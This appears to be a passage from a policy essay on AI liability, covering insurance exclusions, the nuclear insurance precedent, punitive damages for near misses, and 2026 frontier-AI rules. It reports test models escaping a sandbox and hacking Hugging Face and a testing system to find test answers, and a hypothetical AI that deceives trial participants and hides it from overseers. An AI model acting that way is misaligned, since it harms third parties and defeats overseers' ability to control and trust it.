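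Insurers can price AI more confidently when failures are frequent and easy to measure. Munich Re, for instance, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, propose insurance for AI legal advice, with performance-based premiums and continuous monitoring by insurers. Error rates across thousands of small legal matters could provide useful data within months, but they would reveal much less about rare deaths and almost nothing about a catastrophic cyberattack.

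### Silent cover, exclusions and specialist policies

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). It is the worst arrangement for deterrence, because the company has cover but pays nothing extra for taking a risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that insures AI agents. In a July 2026 report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, it estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced.

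In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording for many American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which describes almost everything a frontier developer sells.

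Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could leave the insured company without cover for the claim. By Allen's count, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests.

A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were applying the exclusions until renewals came in. Lyons expects disputes over what the exclusions cover. Courts may take years to settle them, and until then some companies will not know whether they are insured.

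A company whose insurer excludes a risk still has an incentive to be careful, because it has to pay for any harm itself. In the example, it would value the tests at $1.1 million, more than under silent cover but less than under a well-priced policy. It also loses the insurer's second opinion.

AI agents make insurance policies harder to word. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. A post-mortem written with advice from about 700 security chiefs recommended that companies check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does. Earlier that month, the Insurance Services Office had confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for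 agents.

Specialist insurers are moving the other way. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Beazley now asks clients about their AI governance before insuring them. AIUC combines insurance with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, and requires companies to repeat its technical tests at least every quarter, which is close to the release cycles of OpenAI and Anthropic. But these policies mainly serve businesses that use AI or build on it, and Allen reports that the maximum cover is $25 million to $50 million per client.

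### What insurance the developers have

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. One person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's, or a sixtieth of one the size of Meta's with the states.

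Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident.

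OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can set money aside for future claims, which helps victims if the parent later runs short. It provides much less deterrence, because the premium stays within the group and no outsider has to believe that the model is safe. This changes if the captive passes some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers and have their own money at stake.

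Developers also pass risk to their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to each customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, though OpenAI protects customers against some copyright claims. The cap does not bind third parties, so an injured third party can still sue OpenAI directly. But if they sue only the business that used the model, that business may bear most of the loss. Its insurer could then put some pressure on OpenAI by charging more for policies that cover OpenAI's models, provided the business can use other models instead.

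### Can insurers regulate developers?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can often control risk better than government agencies or courts. Insurers see claims from many clients, lose money when they misjudge a danger, and can change their terms without waiting for a legislature. Allen makes a similar argument from American history. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, and building owners follow fire codes largely because they cannot get fire insurance otherwise.

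Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). An insurer that pays to learn which precautions work cannot easily stop competitors from copying the results. A client that dislikes an insurer's questions can move to one that asks fewer. Insurers may also have little to gain from making a whole industry safer, since lower risks eventually mean lower premiums.

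Cyber insurance is the closest recent test, and the evidence mostly favours the doubters. A 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which Allen summarises, found that insurers had competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security. They set shallow security requirements, enforced them unevenly, and arguably helped to finance attackers by reimbursing ransoms. Allen still thinks cyber insurers influenced corporate security more than federal law did. That could be true even if their influence was weak, because federal law covered only a few sectors.

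Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an insurer would have to recover the cost of expert staff and testing from very few clients, who would also know far more about their models than the insurer did. But each premium could be large enough to pay for a serious inspection, and insurers that covered the developers jointly could share the cost of inspecting them.

Most of the exposure to agents is still in policies that do not price it, so Allen's claim that insurance is the most important regulator of American AI deployment seems too strong. When insurers withdraw coverage, they may discourage a hospital or a bank from using AI, but they do not show a frontier developer which safeguard to build.

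### Compulsory cover and the nuclear precedent

A developer that thinks its model is safe may see no reason to buy insurance. Gabriel Weil therefore wants to make liability insurance compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also wants this and cites nuclear power as a precedent.

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full risk of commercial reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought the $60 million of insurance then available, and the federal government promised up to $500 million more. The act limited total liability to the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with contributions from the industry. The table shows the current arrangement for large reactors.

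| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurers | $500 million for each site |
| Second | Every reactor operator, after an accident at any plant | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Above these | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Operators pay the second layer in instalments of at most about $25 million a year per reactor, so the full amount would take seven years to collect. But victims can receive some money quickly. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers began paying the expenses of evacuated families within days. The last lawsuits ended in 2003, and insurers paid a total of about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

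The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Nine months after Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. The sociologist Joseph Rees called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

The price signal is weaker because each reactor's maximum contribution is the same however safely its operator runs it. The government's original fee was $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce, so a 3,000-megawatt reactor would have paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of cover, whatever its safety record. A flat fee for AI developers would have the same fault. Cristian Trout, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes compulsory government cover with fees based on each developer's risk, which the government would estimate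 by surveying experts. The government would not have to wait for loss records, but the fees would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates.

The liability cap also means that an operator does not pay for the worst disasters. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that limiting liability does not limit the harm itself. They still see a use for caps in AI, as a reward for developers that adopt rigorous safety standards under a federal certification scheme.

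The nuclear scheme would be hard to copy for frontier AI. About 95 American reactors share the second layer, but six AI developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion, more than eight times OpenAI's reported cover, to raise the same $15 billion. Electric utilities seldom competed for the same customers when they began inspecting one another, whereas OpenAI competes with Google and would be reluctant to show it unreleased models. Allen adds that a nuclear accident happens at a known site, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, which makes it harder to decide when government support should begin.

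A legal requirement cannot create cover that insurers are unwilling to sell. If Congress demanded $1 billion of outside insurance from each developer and the market offered only $300 million, the rule would effectively ban model releases. Congress could let developers deposit their own money for the rest, which would protect victims but would not provide an independent assessment of the risk. A more workable rule might require whatever cover the market offers, add a shared industry layer, and raise both amounts as insurers gain experience.

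Even then, insurers would lack the federal oversight that nuclear insurers had from the start. A regulator licensed every commercial reactor and set its safety rules, so nuclear insurers were pricing the risk that remained after the government had decided the plant could run.

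## Disasters that no later judgment can price

A court can set damages for a death or a stolen database, and a large developer can pay them, even if the victims wait years for the money. Some disasters would cost more than the developer and its insurers have, or would leave no working court to sue in. Faster courts would do very little to deter these disasters, because delay is not the main reason liability fails in such cases. Gabriel Weil wants to make developers pay for them in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. His remedy also depends on timing, because a smaller accident has to happen before the disaster.

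### When the damages exceed the defendant's wealth

Weil told Filan that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the limit at about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. The richest developers could pay more than that from their own funds. A company is judgment-proof when the damages exceed everything it has, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. The threat of having to pay does not fully deter such a company, because it cannot pay the full amount.

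Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can lose no more than $500 billion, so it expects to pay at most $0.5 billion, a twentieth of the expected harm. Even that estimate is too high, because much of a developer's value rests on future profits, which a disaster could wipe out before the victims collected anything.

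If the victims waited six years for their money, a 12% discount rate would cut the $0.5 billion to about $0.25 billion. An immediate judgment would restore the other $0.25 billion, but the developer would still ignore the remaining $9.5 billion in harm.

The developer also undervalues precautions. Halving the chance of the disaster would be worth $5 billion to society and at most $0.25 billion to the developer. Halving the damage, to $5 trillion, would also be worth $5 billion to society but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way.

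Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because taking care gives a developer some protection from ruin. The table is a test of this argument, using an example from the article in which a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses between three safety regimes and a disaster would do $200 billion of harm. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected payment if liable | Cost plus expected harm to society |
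|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability the developer picks the basic regime, which costs it $60 million in all. If a negligence court is sure to accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer switches to that, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper. But if the court demands the comprehensive regime, the developer goes back to the basic one, because it would rather risk its $5 billion than spend $200 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, but on these figures the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one. Neither rule, according to the article, can adequately deter harm large enough to bankrupt a developer.

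Another proposal, published by Lawfare and Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make the other developers pay what the bankrupt one could not. Each firm's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. If six developers worth $500 billion each gave up everything, they could pay $3 trillion of the $10 trillion. They would have a strong reason to watch one another, as nuclear operators do, but the firm that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $500 billion.

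### Weil's two changes to the law

The first change is strict liability. In a negligence case over a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to take a similarly narrow view of AI. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the model's safeguards were unlikely to hold.

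Weil therefore wants courts to treat the training and release of advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. He told Filan that this would be a relatively modest step for judges, though he did not expect them to take it unless they came to understand AI's risks better.

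Strict liability cannot get money from a bankrupt company, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds punitive damages for near misses. These are accidents small enough for the developer to pay for, but of a kind that could easily have been far worse. As an example, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers.

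1. The drug harms 100 participants by $100,000 each, so compensatory damages are $10 million.
2. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion.
3. The court divides the $2 billion among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

A fuller formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, covers cases in which some injuries say more about the larger danger than others:

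S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total harm that the developer can compensate.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk by only 10%.
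- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

Suppose the same system also harmed another 100 people by $100,000 each through ordinary dosing errors. If EP is 1 for the people it deceived and 0.2 for the others, EA is 0.6. Each person it deceived would receive about $16.7 million in punitive damages, and each of the others about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is now for the deception, which the developer most needs to prevent.

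### Will the smaller accident come first?

Weil's example gives the developer the right incentive only if an accident like the drug trial was almost certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected, before release, to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. The formula allows for this if CT means the harm a developer should have expected before release, but not if it means the harm that actually followed.

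The table applies this to the developer worth $500 billion, whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. It shows the award that would make the developer expect to pay the full $10 billion.

| Chance of a near miss that ends in an award | Near misses per disaster | Award needed | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 10% | 100 | $100 billion | Yes, with a fifth of its value |
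| 2% | 20 | $500 billion | Only by giving up everything |
| 1% | 10 | $1 trillion | No |

Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 warning incidents for every catastrophe, but would probably not deter the most extreme risks if there were only ten. If warning incidents turn out to be rare, he would consider a licensing system as a backstop.

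Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Weil thinks a model might reveal itself early because its goals are narrow or because it tries to seize resources and fails. But a more capable model might behave well until it could succeed, leaving no near miss to sue over. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger. The formula discourages this by keeping the total award high as long as N is high, but a developer that eliminated every small accident would pay nothing.

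The lawsuit also takes time, 5.2 years from release in the middle case described earlier. Weil replies, as he does about liability in general, that developers need only expect the awards. He wants legislatures to write strict liability and the new punitive damages into statute, because litigation alone may establish them too slowly.

This is a good answer to most of the timing objection. At a 12% discount rate, a $10 billion payment due in 5.2 years is worth about $5.5 billion today. That is still eleven times the $0.5 billion the developer would expect to pay under ordinary liability if courts ruled instantly. A statute would also apply to every later model from the day it took effect.

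Liability for near misses cannot help if the disaster comes before any near miss, or before the developer has paid for one. And a developer that expects AI to transform the economy within five years may not care much about damages it would have to pay after that.

### Estimating a disaster that has not happened

Courts would have to estimate N, and Weil suggests testing the model to do so. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model was capable of it, the chance that a capable model would attempt it, and the harm that would follow. They would multiply these three estimates and add the results for all the routes. The total would be a minimum, since the evaluators may have missed some routes. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before release.

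The plaintiffs would also need independent experts. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. Some of these founders may still own shares in the developers, and the organisations rely on the developers' goodwill for access to models.

Experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe could differ widely, and so would the damages based on them. If one expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.0002%, the first estimate implies $2 billion in punitive damages and the second $2 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. Regulators would have to make their estimate before release, while a jury would make its own already knowing how the model had failed.

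Weil's view that juries need only avoid bias is less convincing when an award can exceed what the company owns. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, and juries award $1 billion nine times out of ten and $991 billion the other time. The average award is right, but a developer worth $500 billion can pay only about half of the larger one, so it expects to pay $50.9 billion. Noisy estimates therefore bring back part of the judgment-proof problem.

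Trout, who proposed the compulsory government cover described earlier, doubts that such a signal would make developers more careful, since a strong legal team might be a safer investment than more safety work. Trout also thinks that smaller harms closely linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Developers would pay a fee for the government cover for each training run, whether or not an accident happened. The government would survey experts to set the fees and, to encourage honest answers, pay them more when their answers proved more common than the group had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. This survey method is largely untested on questions like this. Trout also notes that a government could not pay for an existential disaster either.

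### Legal and political obstacles

Current law on punitive damages is a serious barrier to Weil's proposal. It generally requires malice or recklessness, while the proposal would apply to ordinary negligence and even to developers that took reasonable care. In the drug trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensatory damages, far above the constitutional limits described earlier. Weil believes a statute might ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning.

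Recklessness may be easier to prove than he assumes. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages if it defended a release by saying it had been unable to reduce an egregious danger. Some developers could therefore face punitive damages under existing law, although the award would still not include the expected cost of a disaster.

Wrongful death law would also need to change. In almost every state, survivors can sue for their own losses, but nobody can sue for the value of the lost life to the person who died. Weil pointed out to Filan that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero.

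Critics of strict liability point out that courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that merely sell dangerous things, such as guns, and that an activity stops qualifying as abnormally dangerous once it becomes common. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI abilities to spread to many developers soon, which would weaken the case for treating those abilities as unusual.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit. For example, if a developer has to pay whenever someone uses its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, it may make the model refuse such questions far too often. Weil would subsidize developers for the wider benefits. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing these questions, and a separate subsidy for each useful kind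 of answer would be very hard to run.

They also disagree about which harms negligence can cover. Weil thinks it does little when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If other courts applied the same reasoning to AI, they would have less need for strict liability. Weil still has a strong point that strict liability encourages safety research, because a developer that must pay for all harm gains from inventing a better safeguard. Under negligence, a developer need only take reasonable care, so it can stop at the safeguards everyone already uses.

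The political prospects for expanding liability are poor but no longer hopeless. Weil told Filan that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that some state legislators were afraid to oppose the technology industry. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause catastrophic harm. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that the bill covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI could pay $1 billion, so the bill would remove liability for some disasters that the threat of damages can still deter.

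Other proposals would strengthen liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm. On 30 September 2026, several U.S. senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Strict liability alone would help only with disasters whose damages the developer could pay without going bankrupt.

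Some critics of strict liability would rather define concrete duties, which a developer can follow without guessing the size of an unprecedented disaster. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer already used. This could keep pace with releases, because one company's new safeguard would expose its rivals to extra damages within weeks, without waiting for a court. But it would do nothing about dangers for which no developer has found a safeguard, and these are Weil's main concern.

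### The 2026 break-ins as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI models pursued a narrow goal by breaking into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do. The incident came close to Weil's idea of a near miss. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that several other public services had been breached. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that a model had tried to break into the institute's testing system to find the answers to an impossible task.

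Porcaro concludes that courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make developers answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI. If it did, product liability would probably not help, because OpenAI was testing the models and had not sold them to anyone for that purpose. Negligence could apply, and Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. But a break-in that damages no equipment may not count as an injury in tort. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court found no trespass where unwanted emails had not damaged or impaired a company's computers. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would have to develop a new duty, drawing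 on the criminal law against hacking.

Under current law, such a suit would be worth little more than the cost of the clean-up. Under Weil's proposal, its value would depend almost entirely on N. If a jury found that the test had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, punitive damages would be $10 million. If it found a 1 in 1,000 chance, they would be $1 billion, which would give Hugging Face a strong reason to sue. Weil has suggested that some of the punitive damages could go to someone other than the plaintiff.

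Awards that large would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. If OpenAI took nearly a week to trace a break-in that could cost it little in court, a developer facing a $1 billion claim might keep fewer logs or investigate less. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, which would partly offset that incentive. A developer could still settle early and privately, so that no court would estimate how much worse the accident might have been.

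## How rules before release compare in speed and reach

The fourth step of the timing objection is that ex ante regulation, or rules before release, avoids the problem of judgments that arrive too late. A rule already in force does apply to each new model on the day of its release. But recent rules on frontier models took between one and five years to come into force, and the slowest took about as long as a lawsuit with a trial and an appeal. The US government has acted faster, forcing a model off the market three days after its launch, but without a published standard and with little prospect of court review.

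### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability and safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over rules before release where companies understand their products better than regulators do. A developer knows how it trained a model and what its unpublished tests found, and the prospect of damages gives it a reason to act on that knowledge. But intelligence agencies know more than developers about the attacks that hostile groups are attempting, and an agency that receives incident reports from every developer can notice a pattern that no single company would see. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability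 and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that a regulator with better information can correct companies that underestimate a risk, such as the over-optimistic developer described earlier.

For the largest disasters, regulation has an advantage over liability because a developer can follow a safety rule even if it could not pay for the harm the rule prevents. The penalty for breaking the rule must still be large enough to make developers comply. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer whose lead over its rivals was worth $200 million would rather pay that than postpone a launch, so the power to keep the model off the market would be much more effective.

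Companies escape lawsuits when victims cannot trace the harm to them, as may happen when a criminal uses a model to steal bank logins. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that tort law handles harms such as election interference poorly, because they may not injure anyone or damage property. The Raines had their son's conversations with the chatbot, so the difficulty of tracing harm favours regulation much more for cyberattacks than for chatbots.

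Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation. As Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, courts incur costs only after harm, while a regulator generally has to check products that would never have hurt anyone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* suggests leaving very rare events to lawsuits for this reason. That advice doesn't suit frontier AI, where the rarest events may also cause more damage than any company could pay for. Checking would also be manageable, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release about 12 top models a year at their median pace.

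Shavell concluded that society should rely mainly on liability to control ordinary accidents, and that regulation should directly constrain major hazards to health and the environment. Frontier models can cause both kinds of harm. A death after conversations with a chatbot resembles an ordinary tort, while a pandemic started with a model's help resembles an environmental disaster. Shavell's factors therefore favor liability for some of a model's harms and regulation for others.

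### Why using both can work better

In Shavell's 1983 model, a company spends x on care, p(x) is the remaining chance of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

A company that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victims sue, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The company takes too little care if q is below 100% or if it could not pay for all the harm. The regulator cannot tell which companies would do the most harm, so it sets one standard for everyone.

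Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance of an accident if it spends $10 million on safety, and each doubling of its spending halves that chance. An accident would do $100 million of harm at three of them and $1.3 billion at the fourth. Ideally, the three would spend $10 million each and the fourth $36 million. A regulator that knew only the average harm, $400 million, would require each developer to spend $20 million.

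The table shows the total cost of safety and expected harm at all four developers, in millions of dollars. It assumes that they could pay any damages, that victims who sue always win, and, in the third row, that the discount rate is 12%.

| Chance that victims sue | Liability alone | One standard for everyone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 132.1 | 160.0 | 132.1 |
| 50% | 140.1 | 160.0 | 136.5 |
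| 50%, with payment after three years | 150.1 | 160.0 | 141.9 |
| 10% | 229.8 | 160.0 | 160.0 |

In the second and third rows, the best combination is a $10 million minimum standard plus liability. The minimum corrects spending by the three less dangerous developers, and the threat of damages makes the most dangerous one spend more than the minimum. A three-year delay then costs about half as much as under liability alone. In the last row, liability is too weak to add anything, so the regulator has to keep the $20 million standard.

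### How long it takes to make a rule

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models until the EU's governments and Parliament added them during negotiations. Developers of the most capable models now have to test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

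State laws in the United States moved faster. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and incident reports. The table shows the time from each law's proposal to the first day officials could penalise a breach.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Penalties available | Wait | OpenAI release cycles |
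|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 63 months | 25 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months | 5 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months | 9 |

The EU took 63 months, almost the same as the 62 months from release to appeal decision in the middle lawsuit described earlier. The two American laws took less time than the median federal case takes to reach trial. Fining a company takes longer, because officials must investigate first and the company can challenge the result in court.

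This comparison makes regulation look better than it is because it includes only laws that passed. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 took effect almost 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, and it is the weaker of the two. Congress still has not passed a comparable law.

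Rules can also be delayed after they pass. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties, was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the latest. It left the starting dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

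### Applying an existing rule to a new model

Once a rule is in force, it can apply to a new model without delay. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. Pressure to enforce a rule can also come quickly. In February 2026, within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which OpenAI denied.

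Transition periods can cancel this advantage. The AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The eight top models in the earlier release table that came out before August 2025 will all have left their developers' APIs by the 2027 deadline.

A rule can also miss the models it was meant to cover. Ball points out that legislators often define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and that many of these definitions excluded the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. He also notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. He would therefore regulate the company, including its research practices and internal models, instead of each model separately, an approach that fits the pace of releases better.

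SB 53 partly follows this approach by letting each developer write its own safety plan and requiring the developer to follow it. The plan can change as quickly as the technology, without a new law. But a developer can promise very little, and it can weaken its plan before a release if it publishes the change and its reasons.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for all customers late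 that day, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He cited his department's evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. If someone had sued over Fable 5, the appeal would end in August 2031 on the middle timetable.

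The government acted this fast partly because it skipped the steps that make a rule predictable. It had published no standard that Fable 5 failed to meet, so other developers could not tell how to avoid the same order. They learned about as much as they would have from a confidential settlement. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the approach arbitrary and suggested that the administration was continuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

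Anthropic would also have had difficulty challenging the order, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still raise constitutional objections, but a full case would probably have lasted much longer than the order did. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but calls for public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override whenever a president restricts a model. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

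A mistaken order of this kind does limited damage if officials reverse it quickly. Anthropic lost 19 days, about a quarter of its median release cycle. But a company that cannot see the evidence or get a prompt hearing depends on the officials who issued the order to notice their mistake. Export controls also have limited reach because they address foreigners' access to technology, so they are a poor tool for protecting an American teenager from a chatbot.

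### The June 2026 order on access before release

Ten days before the shutdown, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers can voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The framework lets the government access a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release. A 30-day review would take up about 40% of OpenAI's median release cycle.

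The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. However, on 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had agreed to the limit two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI released the model more broadly on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as an involuntary system of approval before release.

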